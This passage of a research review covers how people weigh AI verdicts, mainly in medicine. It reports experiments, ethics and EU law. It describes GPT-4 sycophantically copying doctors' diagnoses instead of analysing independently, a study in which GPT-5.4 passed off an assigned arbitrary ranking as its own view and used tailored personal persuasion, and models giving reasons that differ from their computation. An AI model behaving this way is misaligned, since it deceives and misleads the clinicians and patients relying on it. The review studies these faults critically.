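| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

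Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer, and the language-model chatbot had the largest effect. Its users were also worse at judging which details of an application affected the system's output. According to He and colleagues, better conversation may strengthen people's illusion that they understand how the system works.

The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance, and every group would have been more accurate if it had followed every verdict. The 11% is a rough figure, because each person saw only about three wrong verdicts. The researchers also added the language-model group after planning the rest of the experiment. Still, the difference between that group and the dashboard group was statistically significant.

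In a smaller experiment, letting people question a chatbot neither harmed nor measurably improved their ability to spot a model's errors. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a poor model to predict bicycle rentals. It predicted, for example, that more people would rent bicycles in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Some could question a chatbot about the charts, while the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. When the researchers later asked where the model went wrong, the chatbot group answered correctly 34% of the time and the other group 31%. Guessing would have been correct 17% of the time.

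Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this result, but their figures are compatible with a chatbot making people anywhere from 7 points worse to 13 points better at finding errors. Participants also made little use of the help they had, which limited what the chatbot could do for them.

### Discussing one reason at a time

In both of those experiments, the chatbot explained a verdict that stayed the same whatever the person said. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, tested a system that could change its verdict. They asked 153 people who had been admitted to American graduate programmes to predict whether a university would accept each of four applicants.

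One group began by estimating how much each part of an application, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed its own estimates, and people could discuss any of them by text. GPT-3.5, an early language model, handled the conversation, but a separate statistical model and data on past applicants supplied the evidence. After an argument, the system revised its estimate with this formula:

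new estimate = [(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*A* is the system's estimate, *H* is the person's, *U* is the system's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and *S* is the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the system estimates that an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 10 points, the person thinks they raise it by 10, and *U* is 0.5. If the person gives no argument, *S* is 0 and the estimate stays at −10. If *S* is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway, to 0. Insisting without an argument therefore has no effect, as long as the software scores arguments properly. A false argument with a high score would move the estimate as far as a true one with the same score.

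A second group made a prediction and then saw the verdict with a fixed explanation, and a third worked without AI.

| | Fixed explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right verdicts | 71% | 68% |
| Followed wrong verdicts | 65% | 47% |
| Final accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Trust in the system, out of seven | 5.52 | 4.47 |

Discussion lowered adherence to right verdicts by 3 points and to wrong verdicts by 18, widening the gap between them from 6 points to 21. Ma and colleagues had picked hard cases on which the system was right only half the time, and they warn that the result may not hold for a better system. By the same rough calculation as for expressions of doubt, discussion would do better than the fixed explanation until the system was right more than 18 ÷ (18 + 3), or about 86%, of the time.

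It is less clear that the conversation itself made the difference. The discussion group had to commit to an opinion on every part of the application before seeing the system's view, and the explanation group did not. Someone who has just written down ten reasons may stick to them. The typical person in the discussion group moved less than a tenth of the way towards the system's prediction, compared with more than half for the explanation group, and at least a quarter of the discussion group didn't move at all. The discussion group was also not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. The experiment had no group that wrote down its reasons but couldn't discuss them, which would have settled the question.

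The transcripts do show people finding real faults. The system had learned from biased data to favour American applicants over Asian ones, and 15 of the 48 people in the discussion group objected. One asked why the applicant's country mattered at all. Some also distrusted how readily the system changed its estimates. Eleven people thought it changed them too much, and 13 couldn't tell why or how it had changed them.

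### A critique of the doctor's own diagnosis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a similar idea on 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. A complete answer had three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written them.

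The AI system was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions. It first analyzed the case on its own, listing five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It then built a table that combined its diagnoses with the doctor's. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the doctor, the system or both had proposed it, along with a short critique of the evidence. The doctor could then ask questions or argue.

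The researchers varied when doctors used the system. In the second-opinion order, 43 doctors first answered with their usual references, then pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and the combined table, and revised their answers if they wished. In the first-opinion order, 27 doctors used the system from the start, and the combined table was optional.

| Condition | Average score |
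|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly improved on the usual references. The 3-point difference between them could be due to chance, much as the order made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. In the second-opinion group, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the system and fell in 12. (The summary of the trial puts the AI system's own score at 90% instead of 87%.)

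In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the difference to their design. They may be right, but greater experience with generative AI could explain part of the gain. Only 8% of the doctors in the new trial had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

Conversation probably contributed little. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 doctors wrote nothing to the system beyond the required text, and all 14 still changed their answers after reading its analysis. Some of the changes might have come from looking at the case a second time, because the 75% baseline comes from the same doctors' first attempt.

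We also can't tell from the scores whether doctors caught the system's errors, because a doctor who copied all its answers would have scored at least as high as either group's average.

Conversation played a larger part in *Human-LLM Dialogue Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Emergency Care* (2026), by Sayin, Vo Hong and colleagues. Their system, MedSyn, first shows the physician only the patient's chief complaint. The physician then questions a language model that has the full clinical record. Three senior physicians and four residents, who were still training as specialists, worked on 52 emergency cases with and without the system.

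The residents' average score on hard cases rose from 58.9% to 73.4%. With only four residents, the average would have risen this much if two had improved by 29 points and two hadn't improved at all. When Sayin and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the share of completely correct answers rose by 9.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). On an automated measure that counted any match with the correct diagnosis, the gain was larger, at 15.6 points, and statistically significant.

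The main limitation is that the study had only seven physicians. Its 52 cases can show fairly well how these physicians work with MedSyn, but even more cases wouldn't have shown how others would. The senior physicians asked targeted questions to test a hypothesis, while the residents asked broader ones. Three senior physicians are too few to tell whether targeted questions expose more errors. Learning about the patient from the model is also risky, because a physician can't notice that the model has misreported the record without looking at the record too.

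### Evidence or questions instead of a verdict

Some researchers would remove the verdict. In the 2023 paper *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposed instead that the person suggest a hypothesis and the system supply the evidence for and against it. As Kruschel and colleagues describe the idea, people should be able to probe the model and test their own hypotheses.

In the invented lung nodule example, the doctor might suspect an old infection. The system would reply that old infections often leave round spots like this one, but that this spot contains no visible calcium and was absent two years ago. The doctor could then ask for the same kind of evidence about cancer and compare the two. The system would never state which diagnosis was more likely, so the doctor could not simply approve its answer.

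The proposal works only if the doctor thinks of the right hypothesis, and the radiologists who received a list without melanoma show how easily a doctor can fail to do so. The proposal also withholds useful information. If a system is right 95% of the time, its conclusion is strong evidence, and a doctor who never hears it may do worse.

No experiment described here tests the whole proposal. The closest is the one with the loan chatbot that compared the person's criteria with the system's. That chatbot was no better than the ordinary one at helping people decide when to rely on the AI system. But people using it still saw a verdict, so the result is weak evidence against a form without one. Ma and colleagues cite more encouraging research in which people thought more analytically when they received an explanation with no recommendation. The experiment on false trust is also consistent with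 the proposal, since people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the model's answer.

Danry and colleagues rephrase the explanation as a question. Suppose someone claims that a drug works because a neighbour recovered after taking it. An ordinary explanation would be that one recovery proves little. The question would be "If one person recovered after taking the drug, does it follow that the drug caused the recovery?" The reader has to supply the missing step, which is harder to do without thinking than agreeing with a statement.

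According to Ma and colleagues, such questions helped people recognise flawed statements. They add that such methods can make people rely too little on an AI system and leave disagreements with it unresolved. The benefit also may not carry over to X-rays. A reader can find the flaw in an argument from the text alone, but asking "Does the edge of this nodule look irregular?" doesn't help a family doctor who can't judge the edge. A question can also influence people as much as a statement does if the system asks only about the findings that favour its own answer.

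### When the system gives way

In the second-opinion order of their trial, Everett and colleagues gave the system the case together with the doctor's answers and told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. While the trial was running, they saw signs in the transcripts that it wasn't doing so.

To check, the researchers took 29 cases from each order. When the system had received the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not received them, a comparable overlap occurred in 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small and comes from only two of the six patients, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 14 cases to one in diagnoses.

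Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement and flattery highly.

The trial doesn't show that the system dropped right answers. The system's list had five places, so it could include all three of the doctor's diagnoses and still add two others. In a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, physicians' input even helped generative AI models solve complex cases, according to *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on HealthManagement.org.

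When an AI system copies a doctor's diagnosis, its agreement is less informative. Suppose the doctor is right 70% of the time, and an independent system agrees in 80% of the cases where the doctor is right and 10% of those where the doctor is wrong. When the two agree, the diagnosis is right 95% of the time. If the system instead copies the doctor in half of all cases, a diagnosis they agree on is right only 79% of the time, but the doctor sees the same reassuring message. A hospital can avoid this by having the system record its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

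A system that never changed its answer would be no better, because the recipient could never correct it. One doctor in the trial objected that the system had attributed a fever to the patient that wasn't in the case description. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The system correctly withdrew the claim.

The nodule example illustrates the difference between an objection that should change a verdict and one that shouldn't. The AI system has put the probability of cancer at 70%. The family doctor replies that the nodule doesn't look like cancer and asks the system to look again. The system restates its reasons, stays at 70%, and asks whether the patient has had a recent chest infection. The doctor repeats the objection, and the system again stays at 70%. Then the doctor checks the record and reports that the patient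 had pneumonia in that part of the lung three weeks ago. The system lowers the probability to 37% and recommends another X-ray in a few weeks, since a shadow left by pneumonia should fade.

The system's reasoning follows the standard rule for updating a probability:

odds of cancer afterwards = odds before × (chance of this message if it is cancer ÷ chance if it is harmless)

| What the doctor reports | Chance if it is cancer | Chance if it is harmless | Probability of cancer afterwards |
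|---|---|---|---|
| A family doctor thinks it isn't cancer | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| A radiologist who has studied the film thinks it isn't cancer | 15% | 30% | 54% |
| The patient recently had pneumonia there | 10% | 40% | 37% |

All these numbers are invented, and each row starts from 70%. In the first row, the family doctor can't read the film well enough to object more often when the nodule is harmless, so the objection carries no information. A radiologist's objection carries some, even without reasons. Repeating an objection adds almost nothing in either case, because someone who disagreed a minute ago was likely to disagree again.

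A system that changed its conclusion at the first objection might also have answered that infection now seemed more likely, and that answer would look much like the justified one to the doctor. The doctor can tell them apart by asking which fact changed the system's conclusion.

Models can also fail in the opposite direction. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that language models sorting patients by urgency stick to the patient's first complaint and don't properly account for later information. A system could have both faults, yielding to a confident doctor but giving too little weight to the fact that should have changed its verdict.

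### When the system argues for an arbitrary answer

A persuasive system can lead people to a wrong answer even if it doesn't detect their objections. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) measured how far a language model could move people towards an opinion it had no good reason to hold. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank the companies again. The researchers disguised the companies, which were real, and supplied arguments for and against each.

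The researchers told the model which ranking to defend and rotated through all six possible rankings. The model presented its assigned ranking as its own judgment. It conceded strengths of the lower-ranked companies, answered questions briefly, and occasionally reminded people that the decision was theirs. For half the participants, it also tied its arguments to personal details such as their age, job, income and values.

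| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average distance from the model's ranking at the start (0 to 4) | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Average movement towards the model's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |

The assigned ranking was unrelated to the companies' merits or the person's first choice, so people whom the model didn't influence would on average have moved neither towards it nor away from it. Participants closed more than a third of the distance to the assigned ranking even without tailoring, and more than half with it.

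Tailoring made no detectable difference to how correct, intelligent or trustworthy the model seemed to people. But they noticed the tailoring and reported that the model had influenced them more. People who started furthest from the model's ranking moved the most towards it, although they rated its advice as less correct. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in a chatbot could therefore miss a large change in their decisions.

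The experiment has no right answer, so it can't show that people abandoned correct opinions. Rahman and colleagues chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and people probably change their minds more easily about such a ranking than about a matter of fact. They also told the model to keep arguing, which the maker of a medical system would have no reason to do. But some evidence usually supports a wrong diagnosis, as it did with the irregular but harmless mole, and a model that has given one can generate arguments for it just as easily.

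### Agreement among several AI advisers

A doctor who distrusts one AI system may ask another. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether adding AI advisers helps. In the main experiment, 260 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Every model was right 70% of the time. Participants couldn't reply to the advice, which was fixed text.

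Three advisers produced better final answers than one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly more helpful than one on any task.

With three advisers, people's reactions depended heavily on whether the three agreed.

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong | Switched to a right answer that all three gave | Switched to a right answer that two of three gave |
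|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more willing to keep a right answer, but also less willing to accept a correction. Dissent seems to have made them more independent without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. However, the advisers were unanimous on some cases and divided on others, and the divided cases may have been harder.

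Some participants described social pressure, and one felt obliged to go along once the AI models formed a majority. Others treated the advice as a vote and changed their minds because they thought the majority was probably right. Following a majority can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdict on a yes-or-no question is right about 93% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

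The advisers in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some mistakes. Commercial language models may share mistakes too, since their developers train them on much of the same text. A doctor who sees three matching verdicts can't tell from them whether the systems share mistakes. To judge how much weight to give the agreement, the doctor would need to know how often the systems had been wrong together on earlier patients.

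## What ethicists, the law and AI developers ask of a verdict

A doctor can compare an AI verdict with the scan, the patient's history and other advice. The patient usually has only what the doctor passes on, yet has the most to lose from a mistake. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to specify what a person needs to dispute a verdict. Some of their demands rest on assumptions about how people behave, which we can check against the experiments.

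### What a patient needs to know

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a right to contest a diagnosis is empty if the patient can only say "I disagree" and cannot demand an explanation. They name four aspects of an AI diagnosis that a patient might dispute, and derive 13 pieces of information the patient would need.

| What the patient may dispute | Interest at stake | What the patient must be able to find out |
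|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Privacy, and harm from wrong or outdated records | The types of data; where they came from |
| Bias | Discrimination | The training data; who labelled them; the tests for bias |
| Performance | Harm from a wrong diagnosis | How accurate the system is; how anyone measured that; the main findings behind the diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision |
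| Division of work | Harm from a badly organised process | What the AI system did; what the professionals did; who is legally responsible |

None of the six forms in the invented nodule example covers more than a few of these items. The step-by-step explanation gives the main findings, and the statement of doubt gives a test that could change the conclusion. But much of the list doesn't belong in a verdict. The training data, labelling, bias tests and accuracy figures are the same for every patient, so a hospital could publish them once.

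Ploug and Holm require doctors to tell every patient only one of the 13 items, that an AI system gave advice. They expect most patients to accept the doctor's explanation. But according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, patients rarely learn that an AI system contributed materially to a finding, although several American health systems have begun to mention AI in their consent forms for scans. A patient who doesn't know about the AI system has no reason to ask for the other 12 items.

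Patients may want the right to contest an AI verdict more than opinion polls suggest. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* describes group discussions in which women voted for the values they cared about most and least. Some gave no vote to contestability, responsibility or freedom from bias because they thought any screening service should provide them by default.

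Ploug and Holm also argue that their list of requirements doesn't sacrifice accuracy. A stricter standard, under which a person must be able to follow every calculation the system makes, would rule out some of the best-performing systems. Their list requires only an explanation of how developers built and tested the system and which findings mattered most. Those findings are harder to supply than they seem, because language models often give reasons that differ from the computation behind the answer, as Barez and colleagues found. A hospital could therefore provide a clear list of "main findings" that had little to do with the verdict.

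In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) doubt that current explanation methods can answer patients' questions. A patient might ask which alternatives the doctor considered, whether the doctor followed the AI system's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms has a different diagnosis. They trace such questions to three states of mind: wanting to be sure, being surprised, and suspecting that something is wrong. A surprised patient needs to know why the diagnosis is one disease and not another. A heat map can't provide that, because it marks an area of the scan without showing which feature in that area mattered. The doctor then simplifies the explanation further for the patient.

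They overstate a little when they describe most of these explanations as general accounts of the system. LIME, which they consider probably the most used method, explains a single output by altering the details around it to see which ones affect it. But even a general account can expose an error. In one of their examples, a patient learns that a test result is important for diagnosing the disease, and knows that nobody ever did the test. A person without medical training can check this, as with the smoking history in the nodule example.

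The experiments support the demand for contrast, since arguments for and against a model's answer helped people judge it. They give less support to listing alternatives with their probabilities, because the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues followed far more wrong verdicts from a ranked list than from the other forms. A patient may be less inclined to dispute a diagnosis after seeing four alternatives marked as less likely. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested patients disputing their own diagnoses.

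Rights that depend on patients asking may also go unused. In *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision*, Ploug and Holm say explanation and contestation should be available on request. But some doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues never asked the AI system anything, and doctors are better placed than patients to know what to ask. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites estimates that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. Too much technical detail can also lead patients to defer to the doctor instead of engaging with the explanation.

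Ankolekar would tell patients what the system recommends and for which decision, its confidence level and what that means in practice, its known weaknesses, and the other options. Hospitals could check whether patients can answer questions about these points after an appointment. This is a better test than confirming that someone provided an explanation, though a patient may understand a wrong diagnosis and still not notice that it is wrong.

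A doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, but decision-makers outside medicine may have competing interests, as a lender does in protecting its own money. Ploug and Holm therefore suggest that their list is necessary but perhaps not sufficient for credit and legal decisions. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* describes a broader set of features, including built-in safeguards, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. Outside scrutiny matters more in these settings because whoever explains the decision may have a reason to defend it.

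### When the doctor and the AI system disagree

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system often has to decide quickly what to do. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three common proposals: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. It applies each to an invented case in which a 75-year-old comes to an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of anti-clotting drugs. The doctor prefers close monitoring without the drugs, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding.

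The argument for deferring to the system is that it has learned from far more cases than any doctor. Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment, and that this doctor has evidence the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and what the patient fears. Overruling the system keeps a person in charge, but the guidelines that call for it rarely explain when it is justified. Overruling can also do harm, and Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. Consulting a second doctor might delay urgent treatment or lead to a third recommendation.

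Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure suits every disagreement. They would first look for the reason the doctor and the system disagree. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different values. In the invented case, both recommendations are cautious, but the system's is meant to prevent another clot and the doctor's is meant to prevent a bleed. Recognizing this may lead the doctor to an option that neither had proposed, such as a short course of the drugs.

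This is sensible advice about what to consider, but it doesn't tell the doctor when to change a decision, which is the same weakness they find in the guidelines. Their objection that second opinions take time also applies to some of their own suggestions, such as repeating a test or referring the patient to a specialist. And a compromise between two recommendations isn't necessarily right. A short course of drugs exposes the patient to a needless risk of bleeding if the clot is harmless, and may be too short if the clot is dangerous.

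*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives some idea of how the simple policies would perform when the task is only to read an image. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from pictures of the ear, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 cases. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 of those. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

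These counts set limits on what would have happened under a fixed rule.

| Policy in the 499 disagreements | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keep the clinician's first diagnosis | At most 46 (9%) |
| What the clinicians did | 412 (83%) |
| Always follow the AI system | 379 to 450 (76–90%) |

The first figure is the sum of the 33 correct rejections and the 13 correct first diagnoses that clinicians gave up. The last row gives a range because clinicians were wrong in 71 of the cases in which they rejected the recommendation, and the system may have been right in none, some or all of those. Always overruling the system would have been much worse than what the clinicians did, while always deferring to it might have been somewhat better or somewhat worse.

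More experienced clinicians were right more often when they rejected the recommendation. Professors were right in 11 of 26 such cases, and junior residents in 8 of 48. But the task probably favoured the AI system, because the clinicians were judging images and couldn't examine or question the patients. In the blood clot case, the doctor's extra evidence is the main reason not to defer to the AI system.

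Kempt and Nagel propose requiring a second doctor's opinion whenever the AI system contradicts the first doctor. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats agreement as safe, although the doctor and the system can both be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in four cases, and the rule sends the other 16 of the doctor's 20 errors to a second doctor. But a system that learned from doctors' past diagnoses may repeat their errors. If both are wrong in 12 cases, the rule sends only eight of the doctor's errors to a second doctor.

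Agreement can also make a doctor more confident in a mistake, which researchers call false confirmation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians became more confident when an AI system's information matched their existing plan. One found it reassuring that most other clinicians had also decided against giving fluids. This confidence is justified only if the system's opinion is independent of the doctor's, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system often reproduced the doctor's own diagnoses.

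*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews with cardiologists and patients who expect to use such a system. Several thought that professionals should always check the AI system's conclusions and overrule them when necessary. The paper also warns that doctors may dismiss a correct verdict because they trust their own judgment too much. A rule that only gives doctors the power to overrule the system does not reduce that risk.

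### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 22 gives the person the right to ask for human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject* points out that these rights differ, because someone who asks for human intervention isn't necessarily asking for a different outcome, and nobody has to act on the view a patient expresses.

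The word "solely" excludes most medical AI, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. This is especially troubling when the doctor approves verdicts without reading them, because the patient then gets neither a real human judgment nor the rights that come with an automated decision.

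The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract.

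Under this ruling, the legal status of a verdict can depend on how the recipient uses it. That is hard to establish, because a lender's high rate of agreement with the scores doesn't prove that it accepts them without review. A record of what its staff decided before seeing each score would be better evidence. The ruling was about credit, and it is less clear how it would apply to a doctor who relies heavily on an AI diagnosis.

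In February 2025 the same court considered what a person can learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result could be.

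That last suggestion fits the experiments better than a general account of an algorithm would. A customer who is told "With two fewer missed payments, you would have qualified" can check the number of missed payments against her own records. The statement doesn't show whether that number is a fair basis for the decision, so she could correct a mistake in the data more easily than challenge the method.

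For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as Pozzi and colleagues quote it. There is little reason to think that these powers are enough, because almost every participant in the experiments could override the verdict, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Awareness doesn't solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had trained in evaluating a language model's answers, and errors in those answers still lowered the doctors' scores.

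Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the sorting of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which doesn't bring it under Article 86. Ankolekar presents the article as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven recommendations in general, which is broader than what it covers.

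The dates when Article 14 takes effect are also uncertain. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it was due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 will need to check which timetable is in force.

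Some ethicists think the Act focuses too much on the safety of systems and too little on individual patients. In a commentary described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and colleagues call for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. The right to a second opinion would most help patients who can't judge the reasons in an explanation, because someone else could judge the case for them, but it would also cost the most.

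### What it costs a doctor to disagree

A legal power to override an AI system is less useful if doctors expect to suffer for using it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist whose ultrasound of a patient's thyroid shows a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but to override it the doctor must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. Agreeing takes much less work, so a busy doctor has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the medical evidence.

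Lawsuits may add to that pressure. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had also missed it. They were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the system if they were told how often it raised false alarms.

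The second result makes sense. In the invented head-scan example, a radiologist who dismissed an alert would be right about two times in three. A juror sees only the patient whose bleed the radiologist missed, so without the error rate, the radiologist seems to have ignored an obvious warning. But the jurors in this study read short descriptions and didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate, so the effect in a real trial could be larger or smaller.

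The error rate would also be useful to the radiologist, and much earlier. An alert labelled "about one in three of these is a bleed" would help them decide how closely to look again, and would leave a record of what was known at the time. It could also lead tired staff to dismiss alerts without looking, so a hospital would need to monitor both wrongly accepted and wrongly dismissed alerts.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that more information about an AI system may not settle a disagreement between the system and a doctor, and that hospitals need a procedure for resolving one. It considers three procedures. Letting an algorithm decide is fast and consistent but may neglect the patient's circumstances. A second doctor can consider those circumstances, but consulting one takes time and the opinion may be subjective. Deciding jointly with the patient respects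 the patient's wishes, but patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and a machine when they can't assess either. The choice of procedure depends on the setting, and the doctor remains responsible for acting in the patient's interest.

A hospital could also require doctors to give a one-line reason whether they accept or override a flag, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice. It would then learn which flags doctors reject and why. But writing the reason would take time in every case, and staff might soon use a stock phrase.

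### Rules for expressing doubt

AI developers control the form of a verdict more than doctors or courts do. Clinicians particularly want AI systems to show when an answer is uncertain. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI systems that present wrong conclusions with great certainty. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's error can usually be detected, for example from "the uncertainty in their voice". A confident AI answer lacks that clue, and the surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question it.

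OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how confidently their models should answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and the reasoning it shows should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

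OpenAI's ranking is consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but it helps only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. The guessing rates reported by Artificial Analysis show that both companies' models are still far from doing this.

Anthropic's requirement about reasoning is equally hard to meet, given Barez and colleagues' findings. Both companies also instruct their models not to agree with users just to please them. But a doctor who disputes a verdict also needs the model to revise it in response to relevant facts.

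A group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed add-on software to build doubt into medical AI. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes the main component, an "Epistemic Virtue Score" that compares the system's confidence with the available evidence. If the confidence is too high, the system pauses, flags the mismatch, and asks for specific tests or recommends a specialist. Leo Anthony Celi, the senior researcher, wants doctors to use AI "as a coach" and not as an oracle.

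The group is adding the software to systems based on MIMIC, a large database of hospital records that Celi's team created, and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts. Shryock reports no trial of whether it improves their decisions. A good trial would have to count how often the flag appears on wrong and right verdicts, and record what doctors do next in each case.

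Clinicians may take an AI system's silence as reassurance, as they perhaps did in the experiment on respiratory failure. A flag showing which test to order may be harder to mistake for an all-clear, and it gives the doctor something to do. But the score has to detect missing evidence when the underlying system is overconfident, which may be when the problem is hardest to detect.

In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma support the general aim and add that a system should mark the limits of its scope. If a recommendation depends on what the patient has experienced or wants, the system should say that it lacks this information. In the blood clot case, such a note would have directed the doctor to the patient's fear of bleeding. They also warn that too much caution misleads when the evidence is strong. The figures from Kim and colleagues support this warning, because they imply that expressing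 doubt about answers that are usually right reduces accuracy.

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, goes further and proposes that medical AI explain where its uncertainty comes from. A surgeon may want to know whether the cause is a poor scan, a lack of similar patients in the training data, or the unpredictability of the disease itself. Each calls for a different response, since a new scan solves only the first problem. Explanations of uncertainty made no significant difference in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, but those explanations concerned documents that participants could read for themselves, whereas a doctor can't see which patients a system has learned from.

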